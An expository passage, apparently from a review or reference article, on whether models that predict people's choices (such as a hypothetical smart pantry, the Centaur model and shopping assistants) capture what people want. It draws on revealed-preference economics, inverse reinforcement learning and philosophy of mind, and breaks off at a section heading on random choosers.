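# When a predictive model of what people do counts as a model of what they want

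## Predicting behaviour and attributing wants: the difference and the vocabulary

Many computer systems learn from records of what people click, buy, watch or eat. A *behaviour model* is any model that predicts what a person will do in a given situation, whatever its internal structure. The people who build such models often also treat them as accounts of what the person wants. That is a *preference claim*, and it needs its own support, because people also act out of habit, on false beliefs and against their own resolutions. Economists have argued about moving from behaviour to wants since at least the 1930s under the name *revealed preference*, which derives preferences from choices or defines them by choices. Machine-learning researchers now face the same argument, but they have far more data, and their systems act on the preferences they infer.

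### The smart pantry

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the difference between predicting behaviour and attributing wants with an imaginary appliance. A smart pantry monitors what its owner eats, and its maker promises that the pantry will learn the owner's preferences and stock the kitchen to match. The maker earns nothing from the food and profits only if the owner likes the pantry enough to buy another or tell friends about it.

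Much of this goes well. The milk never runs out, and the pantry orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos tortilla crisps and will eat any within reach. Before the pantry arrived, the owner kept this in check by buying only a few small bags. The pantry switches to large bags, then orders more and more of them. The owner ends up eating far more crisps than they want to and is no longer sure the pantry is worth having.

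The forecast that the owner will empty a large bag is correct every time, so the story does not depend on a bad prediction. It does not depend on greed either, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with an earlier version of the example. A party guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips, and a kind host refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill, but the host would have seen the same empty bowl.

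### Three questions

The maker of the pantry has predicted what the owner will do and used that prediction to answer two other questions: what the owner wants, and what the pantry should do for the owner.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than the specialist cognitive models did in all but one experiment. Its logarithmic score corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the choice a person actually made, against 57% for the specialist models. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that this approach leads to a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that Centaur could equally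 well have learned to reproduce the behaviour of people who remember long word lists better than short ones, which no serious theory of memory allows. Their objection is about cognition in general, but it also applies to wants. If a model can fit almost any regular pattern of choices, a good fit is weak evidence about what produced the pattern.

Predicting what a person will do is different from knowing what they want, but commercial labels tend to conflate the two. In June 2026 the delivery company Gopuff and the AI developer SpaceXAI announced Go, a shopping assistant that uses the time of day, the customer's location and past orders to fill a cart the customer can buy with one tap. In *How Gopuff's Go agent shops with Grok*, the developer, under the name SpaceXSI, describes Go as an assistant that "knows what you want" and lists "past preferences" among its inputs. This description relabels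 the order history as preferences. Go may well please its customers, but sales figures could not show whether it does. The grocery delivery company Instacart reports that its own cart-building assistant drives bigger orders (PYMNTS, *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders*, 2026), but a system that only predicted purchases could do that too.

Knowing what a user wants does not settle what a system should do. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) criticises designers for inferring from behaviour both what users would rationally prefer and what would improve their welfare, which can differ. Suppose the maker somehow learned that the owner wants two small bags a week. Should the pantry refuse a late-night request for a third, ask whether the owner is sure, or deliver it? That depends on whether the owner ever agreed to be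 restrained, and perhaps on health effects the owner doesn't care about. The measure used to judge a system is also a choice. In research on recommender systems, "regret" usually means the loss from recommending suboptimal things while still learning what works. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead defines it as what the user lost by following the recommendation, an approach that few studies take.

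### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and colleagues call a task an *inversion problem* when its goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not directly measure, so the analyst must infer the mental state from the behaviour it caused. They find this problem in Facebook's ranking of friends' posts and in software that learns from radiologists' diagnoses.

They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander can't see obstacles and has to work out their distance from the time a pulse of sound takes to return. This requires knowing the speed of sound in water, which varies with temperature, pressure and salinity. At 1,500 metres per second, an echo after two seconds means an obstacle 1,500 metres away. If the assumed speed is 10% too high, every distance comes out 10% too long, and ten thousand more pings would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

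This is why more data alone does not solve an inversion problem. Inferring wants from behaviour requires a theory of how wants produce behaviour, just as the commander's inference requires the speed of sound. Another year of kitchen records will improve the forecast of how many crisps the owner eats, but it will not show whether eating them expresses a want or a lapse unless we have a theory on which the two would leave different traces.

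If anything, the comparison makes inferring wants from behaviour look easier than it is. Physicists can check the speed of sound against a distance they have measured some other way, but there is no such independent measure of wants. In a footnote, Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as "what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously", and they concede that we can never hope to measure true preferences. They also admit that psychology mostly gives the direction of an effect rather than its size. An engineer can learn from it that people rely more on stereotypes when they act automatically, but seldom how much more, and an inversion requires the amount.

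A partial inversion can still be useful. People click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down. Researchers measured this habit with eye-tracking, and engineers used the measurements to stop their ranking systems from treating every click as a reliable sign of what the searcher wanted. This required only a decent estimate of one bias in clicks, not a complete theory of the searcher's mind.

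### The terms

Stating a theory of this kind exactly takes about half a dozen terms.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written π(a|s) for action a in situation s. Economists normally use the word for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026) warn in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the pantry's owner is in the kitchen at ten in the evening with crisps and apples within reach, and takes crisps on 73 evenings in 100 and an apple on the other 27. The owner's policy for that situation is 0.73 for crisps and 0.27 for an apple. A behaviour model is an estimate of a policy.

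A *reward function* assigns each action or outcome a number for how good it is for the person. Economists call this utility. If a quiet evening has a reward of 3 for someone and a party has a reward of 1, those numbers measure how much each matters to that person and are not payments.

A *belief* is something the person takes to be true, with some degree of confidence. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, imagine someone who may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. An observer who assumes that everyone knows the opening hours will fail to infer that the person likes noodles.

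*Discounting* means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. The textbook version multiplies the reward by a constant factor between 0 and 1 for each day of delay. A person who discounts this way and takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow must also take $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31, because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People often do not behave this way. Evans and colleagues use a *hyperbolic* rule, which in its simplest form divides a reward by one plus the number of days' delay. Under this rule, tomorrow's $110 counts as 55, less than the 100 for today's $100. But $110 in 31 days counts as 110/32, or 3.44, more than the 100/31, or 3.23, for $100 in 30 days. The person therefore prefers the later $110 in advance, but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

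A person's *planner* is whatever turns their reward function into behaviour, and it includes their biases and errors. The term comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017). *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* treats the planner as a function that maps a reward function to a policy. Evans and colleagues give an example of two people with similar rewards but different planners. Alice and Beth both set out for a vegetarian cafe, and both discount hyperbolically. Alice takes the shortest route, which passes a donut store. She does not foresee that she will give in when she gets close, and she eats donuts. Beth foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route and eats at the cafe.

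*Softmax choice* is the planner that researchers assume most often. It says that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

π(a|s) = exp(α · Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(α · Q(s,b))

Here Q(s,a) is the value of action a in situation s, including both its immediate reward and its later consequences, and the sum in the denominator runs over every available action b. The number α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If crisps have a value of 2, an apple has a value of 1, and α is 1, the probability of choosing crisps is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. This probability rises to 95% when α is 3 and falls to 50% when α is 0.

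There are two ways to read that 73%. Armstrong and Mindermann describe softmax choosers as "noisily rational", which makes the 27 apple evenings slips. In the economists' derivation, which Rawat and Rust set out, the owner makes no slips. Each evening, considerations that the observer cannot see (a sore tooth, say) raise or lower the value of each option, and the owner takes whichever is best that night. If those unseen changes follow a particular bell-like distribution, the result is exactly the same formula. The observer therefore cannot tell from these data whether the owner chose an apple by mistake or for a good reason, and that difference matters a good deal for a claim about preferences.

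The pantry can misjudge what its owner wants when it uses the softmax formula backwards, to infer wants from choices. As long as α is positive, the better option is always more likely, so an analyst who assumes softmax choice without bias has to conclude that the owner likes best whatever they eat most often. If the owner chooses crisps 73% of the time, the analyst infers that crisps are worth one unit more than apples. But a biased planner can make the same choices with different wants. Suppose crisps bring 4 units of pleasure tonight and 4 units of regret tomorrow, an apple brings 1 unit of pleasure tonight and nothing afterwards, and the owner discounts hyperbolically, so that tomorrow counts half. At the moment of choice, crisps are worth 4 − 2 = 2 and the apple is worth 1, so the softmax formula again gives 73% for crisps. When both days count equally, however, crisps are worth 0 and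 the apple is worth 1, so the apple is better by one unit.

Both models make the same predictions about these evenings but lead to opposite advice on what to stock. The second model's advice follows only if the undiscounted total counts as what the person wants, and no amount of data from the kitchen establishes that. In their 2022 model, Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that what the person wants is what their patient, long-run self wants, and they treat the impulsive self as an obstacle.

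### The same line in economics and machine learning

Economists have long distinguished *reduced-form* models, which summarise behaviour, from *structural* models, which try to recover the preferences and beliefs behind it. Rawat and Rust match this to a distinction in machine learning. *Imitation learning* reproduces observed behaviour without necessarily inferring a reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour. They treat the policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, as the reduced-form model, and structural methods try to work back from it to preferences and beliefs. Economists use structural methods to analyse public policies that nobody has yet tried, a purpose Low and Meghir also stress in *The use of structural models in econometrics*. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars very heavily for so long, and with so little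 variation, that its records hardly show how drivers would respond to a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. A reduced-form model can also forecast the effects of some tax changes, if past variation covers them, but it cannot be used to work out who would be better off. The structural model can, but only by assuming that people choose rationally given their beliefs, so its welfare estimates are no more reliable than that assumption.

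### The decisions, in order

Anyone who wants to call a good behaviour model a preference model has six decisions to make. The order matters because a test is useful only once they have said what it is meant to test.

1. What is "want" to mean? It could be what the owner picks, what the owner would pick after some thought, or what would make the owner's life go better.
2. How much of the behaviour reflects beliefs, or simply the options on offer? An owner who never eats mangoes may dislike them, or may never have found one in the pantry.
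3. How many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and do they disagree about anything that matters for the intended use?
4. What may one assume about the person's mistakes, and what supports the assumption?
5. Does the job call for a reward function at all, or would a faithful copy of the person's actions do?
6. What observation, outside the data used to fit the model, would show that the preference claim is false?

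## Choosing what "want" is to mean

The maker of the smart pantry could mean at least four things by saying that the owner wants crisps, and each needs different evidence.

| Sense of "want" | "The owner wants crisps" means that | What a model must show |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in choices | the owner takes crisps when crisps and other foods are on offer | It predicts the choices, and the choices are consistent enough to fit a single ranking |
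| A mental state that helps cause choices | something in the owner's mind, combined with the owner's beliefs, leads them to take crisps | When beliefs or options change, behaviour changes as that state would make it change |
| The best interpretation of behaviour as a whole | the most predictive account of the owner as a rational agent includes a want for crisps | Attributing wants predicts things that equally simple descriptions without wants do not |
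| A considered preference | the owner would choose or endorse crisps after informed, unhurried thought | It predicts what people choose or endorse under those conditions |

What a person wants can differ depending on which of these senses we use. If a want is a pattern in choices, the owner wants crisps, because they eat any within reach. If it is a mental state, the owner has a craving for crisps and also a wish to eat fewer. An interpreter who considers all of the owner's behaviour, including the earlier habit of buying only small bags, would probably say the owner has both a taste for crisps and a policy of limiting them. If a want is what the owner would choose after some thought, they might want two small bags a week.

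The appropriate sense of "want" depends on what the model is used for. A wholesaler forecasting demand needs only the pattern in what people buy. A company that stocks people's kitchens and tells them it is serving their wishes is claiming more than that pattern supports.

### Wellbeing is something else

None of the four senses is the same as wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for them. The economist Amartya Sen gave the standard argument for distinguishing choice from welfare. *Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) describes three motives, which *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid 2005) lists as self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A self-interested person aims at their own welfare, which depends only on the goods they enjoy. With sympathy, other people's fortunes affect one's own welfare. Your motive is sympathy if hearing that someone is being tortured makes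 you feel sick and you act to stop it, and commitment if hearing about it leaves you feeling no worse but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and is annoyed when B takes the large apple. A says he would have taken the small one, so B asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have picked. If A would have picked the small apple out of sympathy, because B's pleasure in the large one pleased him, he would have lost nothing by B's choice. His annoyance suggests that he would have picked it out of commitment to good manners, even though it would have left him worse off.

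Commitment therefore breaks the link between what a person chooses and what makes that person better off. Someone who gives up a Saturday to campaign for a cause may have chosen to go, felt a real desire to do so, and stood by the decision after long thought, yet had a worse day than if they had stayed home. A model could be right about what this person wants in all four senses and still be wrong about their wellbeing.

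Even careful writers conflate what people want with what is good for them. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) usefully separate "behavioural" preferences, which summarise choices, from "mental" ones, which are attitudes. But they also write that mental preferences reflect a person's wellbeing. Sen's campaigner has a mental preference for going that does not reflect the campaigner's wellbeing.

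### Want as a pattern in choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics, because nobody knew how to measure it and he thought a science should not rest on something it could not measure. He tried to derive the laws of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. One restriction was that a shopper who buys bundle A when bundle B is affordable should not buy B when A is affordable. Samuelson could not recover every implication of the older theory this way, but Hendrik Houthakker did so in 1950 with a stronger restriction. This line of research eventually produced a method for calculating utility, when Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

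"Revealed preference" has come to cover several distinct positions. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates three:

- a research programme, which develops tools for getting from choice data to utility functions and from there to predictions of new choices;
- a thesis about evidence, that economists should use only data about choices;
- a thesis about what preferences are, that a preference is nothing over and above a pattern in choices.

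One can accept the tools but reject both theses, as Beck does. One can also accept the restriction on evidence and still believe that preferences are real mental states. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) regard this combination as coherent and point out that the word "revealed" suggests it, since behaviour can only reveal something other than itself.

The best-known recent defence of the strict position is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List find three claims in it: only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, a theory's content is only what it implies about choices, and a theory should ideally represent people as maximising something. On the second and most radical claim, two accounts of the pantry's owner that agree about every choice the owner could ever face would count as one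 theory, even if one attributes those choices to a love of crisps and the other to a compulsion. Hausman's *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011) quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's line that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous.

There are good reasons to define a preference as a pattern in choices. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and psychologists disagree about the details. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that a theory that ignores these mechanisms can cover choices produced by any of them. It can even cover rats and pigeons, whose choices sometimes fit its axioms. The definition also removes a possible source of error, because the analyst doesn't have to infer preferences from choices.

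Dietrich and List reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, economists could have theories about minds even if their only evidence were records of choices. Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices permanently, since other sciences have repeatedly found ways to observe what they once could not. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

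A game described by Rubinstein and Salant shows what such content might be. Two friends each go to either the beach or the cinema, and they can't call each other. Both would most like to meet at the beach, then to meet at the cinema, and would least like to miss each other. Each friend's choices can reveal that they would rather go wherever the other goes. Neither can choose between the two meetings, because neither controls where the other goes. But to help them, we would need to know that they both prefer to meet at the beach.

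Rubinstein and Salant also imagine a person whose desires we could measure, and who acts to satisfy them as little as possible, perhaps because of a mental problem or a badly chosen rule of thumb. This person's choices are consistent, so an economist could write a utility function that fits all of them, but it would rank options in the reverse order of the person's desires.

A behaviour model can support a preference claim of this first kind fairly easily. It has to predict choices, and those choices have to be consistent enough for a ranking to summarise them, which economists can check with formal tests. Some choices don't meet this condition. Dietrich and List take from Sen the case of a polite dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and picks the medium one. When only the medium and the small are left, the guest picks the small one. No ranking of the three apples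 produces both choices, because the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium. Both choices make sense because the guest does not want to be seen taking the biggest apple. To fit a ranking to this behaviour, the analyst has to describe the options in terms such as "the biggest one left" instead of by size alone. A central question in the dispute is whether the analyst can do this without already knowing something about the guest's motives.

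### Beliefs and the description of the options

Most philosophers of economics reject the view that preferences are patterns in choices, and one of their two main reasons is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make poor predictions about his next meal. The observer recorded the choice correctly but got the preference wrong, which would be impossible if the preference were nothing more than the choice. Hausman concludes more generally that preferences are subjective states that determine choices only together with beliefs.

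Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that beliefs are needed, but only to describe what the person was choosing between. On her view, Sam chose "a spoonful of avocado" over nothing, rather than wasabi over nothing, and with the option described that way, the preference can be a pattern in choices after all. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to agree with what the person believes about the options and to include any feature they perceive whose presence or absence would change their choice.

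Thoma's own mornings show why the second condition is needed. One day she drinks coffee, and the next day she drinks tea, although both are in the house each time. Her flatmate can easily explain this: she prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. But he cannot write down a consistent preference between "coffee" and "tea". Nor can he call her indifferent, because on each day she would have gone to a little trouble to get the drink she chose. He needs options such as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". To cover more mornings, he will also have to include how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is late, and whether a tea drinker she hopes to impress is present.

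The same technique makes the pantry owner's choices consistent. The owner buys small bags of crisps in the shop but finishes large ones in the kitchen. No single ranking of "more crisps" and "fewer crisps" fits both choices, but a ranking that includes "crisps in the kitchen" and "crisps in the shop" does. That ranking doesn't settle what the pantry should do, because it only records that the owner chooses differently in the two places. The maker still has to decide which choice the pantry should serve.

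Thoma's second condition also admits features that nobody would call reasons. Rubinstein and Salant describe a manager who receives two job candidates' files in alphabetical order and always takes the top one without reading either. The file's position is a perceived feature that changes the choice, so it goes into the description, and the manager is counted as preferring candidates on top of the pile. This correctly summarises the manager's behaviour but is useless as a guide to whom the manager would like to hire.

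Beck's main objection is that the second condition brings back what Thoma wanted to leave out. A description of tea should mention the meeting but not the colour of the kitchen door, which Thoma also perceives, because the meeting changes her choice and the door does not. The obvious explanation is that she cares about being calm in meetings but not about the door. Finding the features that affect a person's choices is therefore the same task as finding out what motivates the person, and Thoma has only relabelled it.

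Thoma could answer that an experimenter can tell the person choosing about a meeting and watch which drink she takes. This would show that meetings matter to her choices without any theory of why. But the experimenter has to know that she believed what she was told, and Guala, in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), objects that this relies on the kind of psychological concept that revealed preference theorists set out to eliminate.

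Hausman adds that we usually infer what people believe partly from what they do, which requires assumptions about what they want. In reply to the coffee and tea example, he argues that descriptions of actual choices are no more fine-grained than descriptions of ordinary desires, since all anyone observes is coffee on one day and tea on the next. If "preference" also covers choices a person has never faced, it refers to a disposition to choose in a certain way given certain beliefs, and he counts that disposition as a mental state.

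The dispute matters less to someone building a model than these writers' shared view that a record of choices has to come with an account of what the person thought the options were. A log of clicks or purchases seldom includes that account.

### Want as a mental state that helps cause choices

The other standard objection is that equating preference with choice makes explanations of choice circular. Economists often say that people choose things because they prefer them. If preferring the vegetarian dish is the same as choosing it, this amounts to saying that a diner chose the dish because the diner chose it.

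Some philosophers have tried to avoid this circle by treating one choice as the cause of another. On the theory they use, X causes Y if a change made only to X would change Y. Beck tests the idea on a standard axiom of decision theory, which implies that someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss that might win them coffee to one that might win them tea. If the first choice caused the second, then forcing the drinker's hand onto the tea, without changing anything in their head, should make them choose the coin toss for tea. But whatever made the drinker like coffee is still there, and it still favours the coin toss for coffee. The sensible conclusion is that neither choice causes the other, and that something in the drinker causes both.

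That "something" is the second sense of "want". Dietrich and List defend it with *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, however the brain carries it out. Beliefs represent the world to the person, and preferences motivate action. A cat comes into the kitchen because it wants to eat and believes there is food there. If its owner lets it smell food in the living room instead, we can predict that it will go there without tracing its neurons, and knowing them would probably not help.

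Dietrich and List argue that preferences and beliefs are real. Our best theories of decision-making include them. In any normal science, we provisionally accept that the things our best theories require exist, as physicists do with quarks. Economics is a normal science, so we should accept that preferences exist. The argument is valid, but its first premise looks less secure now than it did in 2016. The language model Centaur predicts choices better than most specialist theories, and nobody built a preference ranking into it. If "best theory" means the best predictor, the premise could turn out to be false. Dietrich and List need "best" to include explaining behaviour, which Gul and Pesendorfer don't ask of an economic theory.

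Thoma has a different objection to functionalism. The preferences in a decision model concern very specific options, such as coffee on a morning with no meeting, enough milk and time to spare, while ordinary desires are for much simpler things, such as the taste of coffee. When she makes coffee half asleep, she thinks only of coffee and forms no attitude to the full description, although she would have made tea if there had been a meeting. So the detailed preferences in the model do not play the role of desires. She treats them as summaries of choices, from which we can infer the simpler desires that explain those choices.

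Thoma therefore gives the maker of the pantry little support, even though she defends the view that preferences are patterns in choices. She applies that view to a technical term in decision theory and has never claimed that ordinary desires are patterns in choices. She also thinks that a list of detailed preferences leaves the interesting question open. In her example, a child swaps cards with pictures of mythical creatures. We could describe both cards in full detail and record which one the child preferred, and still not know whether the child took the new card because of its picture or in spite of it. A reward function that assigns a number to every situation in a kitchen has the same limitation.

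Beck replies that functionalists can take the role of a preference from economic theory instead of everyday talk about desires. The preference is then the whole mechanism that leads Thoma to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, whether or not all of it is conscious or active on a given morning. He adds that if we observed her only on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit every observation. It would be an adequate summary of what she did, but false as a claim about the mechanism, because it rules out the effect of a meeting.

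Beck also uses an example of Guala's to show that evidence other than choices can matter. Tony and Vince both give nothing towards the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks that nobody else will give, and he is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. They made the same choice, but their feelings are a reason to expect that Tony would give if he thought his neighbours would, and that Vince still wouldn't. To describe this kind of want, a model has to get such differences right as well as predict that both men will keep their money.

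Thoma and Beck disagree about whether knowing which features change a person's choices amounts to knowing the person's motives, and about whether everyday psychology or scientific theory should define the role of a preference. They also disagree about whether calling a complicated mechanism a preference explains anything. Thoma thinks it adds nothing to a description of the choices, while Beck thinks it narrows down what could have produced them. Guala rejects both sides' starting point. He holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that different kinds of mechanism can underlie them. This would explain why economists are reluctant to say what preferences are.

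### Want as the best interpretation of behaviour

In "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a method of prediction that attributes wants without first settling what goes on inside the head. He calls it the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats something as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to do what would best get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. For Dennett, having beliefs and wants amounts to being something whose behaviour this method reliably predicts. A person's wants are the ones in the most predictive interpretation of this kind.

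A model can predict behaviour accurately without being a model of wants, as Dennett's own examples show. He imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict human behaviour from the motion of particles, without ever thinking of people as having wants. One of them competes with an Earthling to predict what will happen after a woman answers the phone. From her side of the conversation, the Earthling gathers that her husband is on his way home with his boss and will pick up some wine, and so predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation, and is amazed that the Earthling could make it without that calculation.

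Both predictions are correct, but only the Earthling made one by attributing wants to the husband. On Dennett's view, the husband has wants because the Earthling's method works on him, but the Martian's calculation does not identify them. A model may likewise predict behaviour accurately without identifying what people want, so its accuracy alone cannot show that it is a model of their wants.

Attributing wants also has to improve our predictions. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world. We can correctly predict from this that the lectern will stay put, but we could have predicted that without attributing beliefs or wants to it. Saying "the owner wants to do whatever the owner does" doesn't improve our predictions either, nor does attributing a want for crisps based only on a count of empty bags.

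Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) argues that data contain a pattern if there is a shorter way to describe them than listing them item by item, even if the short description makes some errors. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is late or whether guests are coming, might affect whether the pantry's owner takes crisps or an apple. A complete list of situations has 2^20 rows, or 1,048,576. If a weight for each fact and one starting value predicted the choices nearly as well, 21 numbers would replace more than a million rows. Those numbers would describe a real pattern, but they would not yet attribute wants to the owner, because "the owner does at ten o'clock what they did yesterday at ten o'clock" can be a short and accurate description too. A model of wants has to combine them with beliefs. It should predict, for example, that the owner will walk past a cupboard they know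 is empty and open one they wrongly think is full.

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains a well-known objection to judging minds by behaviour. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. Their machine looks up the conversation so far, finds a stored one that begins the same way, and types the next line. It would pass for an intelligent person throughout the hour, yet Block holds that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking. If Block is right, something can behave exactly like a person with beliefs and wants without having any.

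A defender of Dennett can reply that no such machine could exist, because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every line and the table would soon need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Anything that really behaved this way would need a more compact internal organisation. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, since it is about what intelligence is. Philosophers still disagree about how much we should conclude from such impossible cases.

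Suppose a table correctly lists what the pantry's owner will do in each of those million situations. None of its entries describes what the owner wants. On Dennett's view, the table contains enough information for an interpreter to work out the owner's wants, but someone would still have to do that and then show that those wants predict the owner's behavior well. Even the most permissive of the serious theories of wanting therefore requires predicting behavior from attributed wants.

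This third sense also has two weaknesses. First, Dennett's method starts by assuming that people want what they believe is good for them, which reintroduces wellbeing. Sen's campaigner shows why this can only be a first guess, to be dropped when behaviour contradicts it. Second, Dennett accepts in "Real Patterns" that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs and wants to the same person, each with its own pattern of errors, and that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. Anyone who claims to have found a person's wants in this sense should therefore check whether a rival interpretation does equally well.

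### Want as a considered preference

In the fourth sense, what a person wants is what they would choose or endorse after informed, unhurried thought. Kleinberg and colleagues use a similar definition. In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi similarly called a person's preferences "true" if the person would have them with all the relevant facts, after reasoning with the greatest possible care, and in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

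Such a preference may not match anything in the person's current choices or state of mind. Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want clear fluids, so his considered preference differs from his choice, his craving and the best interpretation of his behaviour, all of which favour milk.

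The definition leaves open how much information the person should have and how long they should think. What someone chooses can also differ from what they endorse. They may keep choosing crisps after careful thought while wishing they didn't. A preference claim of this kind needs to specify the procedure, because different procedures may produce different answers.

People may not have a preference until someone asks. Thoma cites psychological evidence that people typically construct their preferences on the spot when researchers ask about anything but very simple options. If so, an interview about snacks partly creates the preference it measures. The result can still be useful, and some welfare economists build their measures on choices made under good conditions. To claim that the model captures what owners want in this sense, the pantry's maker would have to give some owners the facts and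 time to think, record what they then choose or endorse, and check whether the model predicts it.

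## Separating wants from beliefs and from the options offered

One-off purchases are the easiest choices to analyse because a shopper sees some prices, picks a basket of goods and pays. Economists can test whether a list of such purchases fits a single ranking of baskets. A company could run the same test on a customer's order history before calling it a record of preferences, so it matters how strongly passing supports that description.

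### Afriat's theorem

If a shopper buys one basket when another costs no more, the shopper presumably likes the chosen basket at least as much. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, call the chosen basket "revealed preferred" to the other. The preference is strict if the other basket was cheaper, because the shopper could have bought it and something extra.

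Suppose Ann and Ben each make two trips to buy bags of crisps and bags of apples, and spend £10 each time.

| Shopper | Price of crisps and apples | Crisps and apples bought | Cost | Cost of the same shopper's other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £1 and £2 | 2 and 4 | £10 | £8 |
| Ann | £2 and £1 | 4 and 2 | £10 | £8 |
| Ben | £1 and £2 | 4 and 3 | £10 | £11 |
| Ben | £2 and £1 | 3 and 4 | £10 | £11 |

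Ann fails the test because each time she bought one basket, she could have had the other for £8. Her choices therefore imply that she prefers mostly apples to mostly crisps and also mostly crisps to mostly apples, which no ranking allows. Ben passes, because he could not afford either of his baskets when he bought the other.

With more purchases, an inconsistency can also run through a chain, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out every chain that returns to its starting point and contains at least one strict preference. People who maximise utility, and can always think of some improvement to their basket, will satisfy GARP. Afriat's theorem shows the converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some utility function that increases with the amount of each good explains every purchase on the list.

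The theorem guarantees only that some such function exists, and Afriat's method of constructing one shows how much this leaves open. We look for a utility u for each basket, and a positive number λ for the value of an extra pound on each trip, such that for every pair of trips s and t:

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (how much more basket s would have cost on trip t)

For Ann, the other basket would have cost £2 less on both trips, so each basket would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. For Ben, it would have cost £1 more on both trips. If we set both values of λ to 1, the formula requires the utilities of his two baskets to differ by no more than 1. We can give the basket with more crisps a utility of 0.5 and the other 0, or the reverse. Either way, the right-hand side of the formula gives two values for every possible basket, one for each trip, and assigning each basket the lower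 value gives a complete utility function. Both functions explain everything Ben bought, but they predict different choices if he is offered either basket for free.

*Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) therefore describes the task as finding the whole set of preferences that fit the data. The set shrinks as the shopper makes more purchases at more varied prices.

A shopper can fail the test only if we also assume something about wants. A person who did not care what they ate could buy any basket at any price, so a utility function that gives every basket the same number fits all possible data. The usual assumption is a weak one, that for any basket, the shopper would prefer some slightly different basket.

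Even so, purchases that pass may not show what the smart pantry needs to know. Suppose its owner wants two bags of crisps a week, would rather not have a third, and can always use more apples. The owner buys two bags and spends the rest on apples. By Afriat's theorem, those purchases also fit a utility function on which another bag of crisps is always an improvement. They can't distinguish someone who doesn't want a third bag from someone who wants it but not at that price. A shop can ignore this difference, but it matters for the pantry because the pantry delivers crisps unasked.

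### How easily random choosers pass

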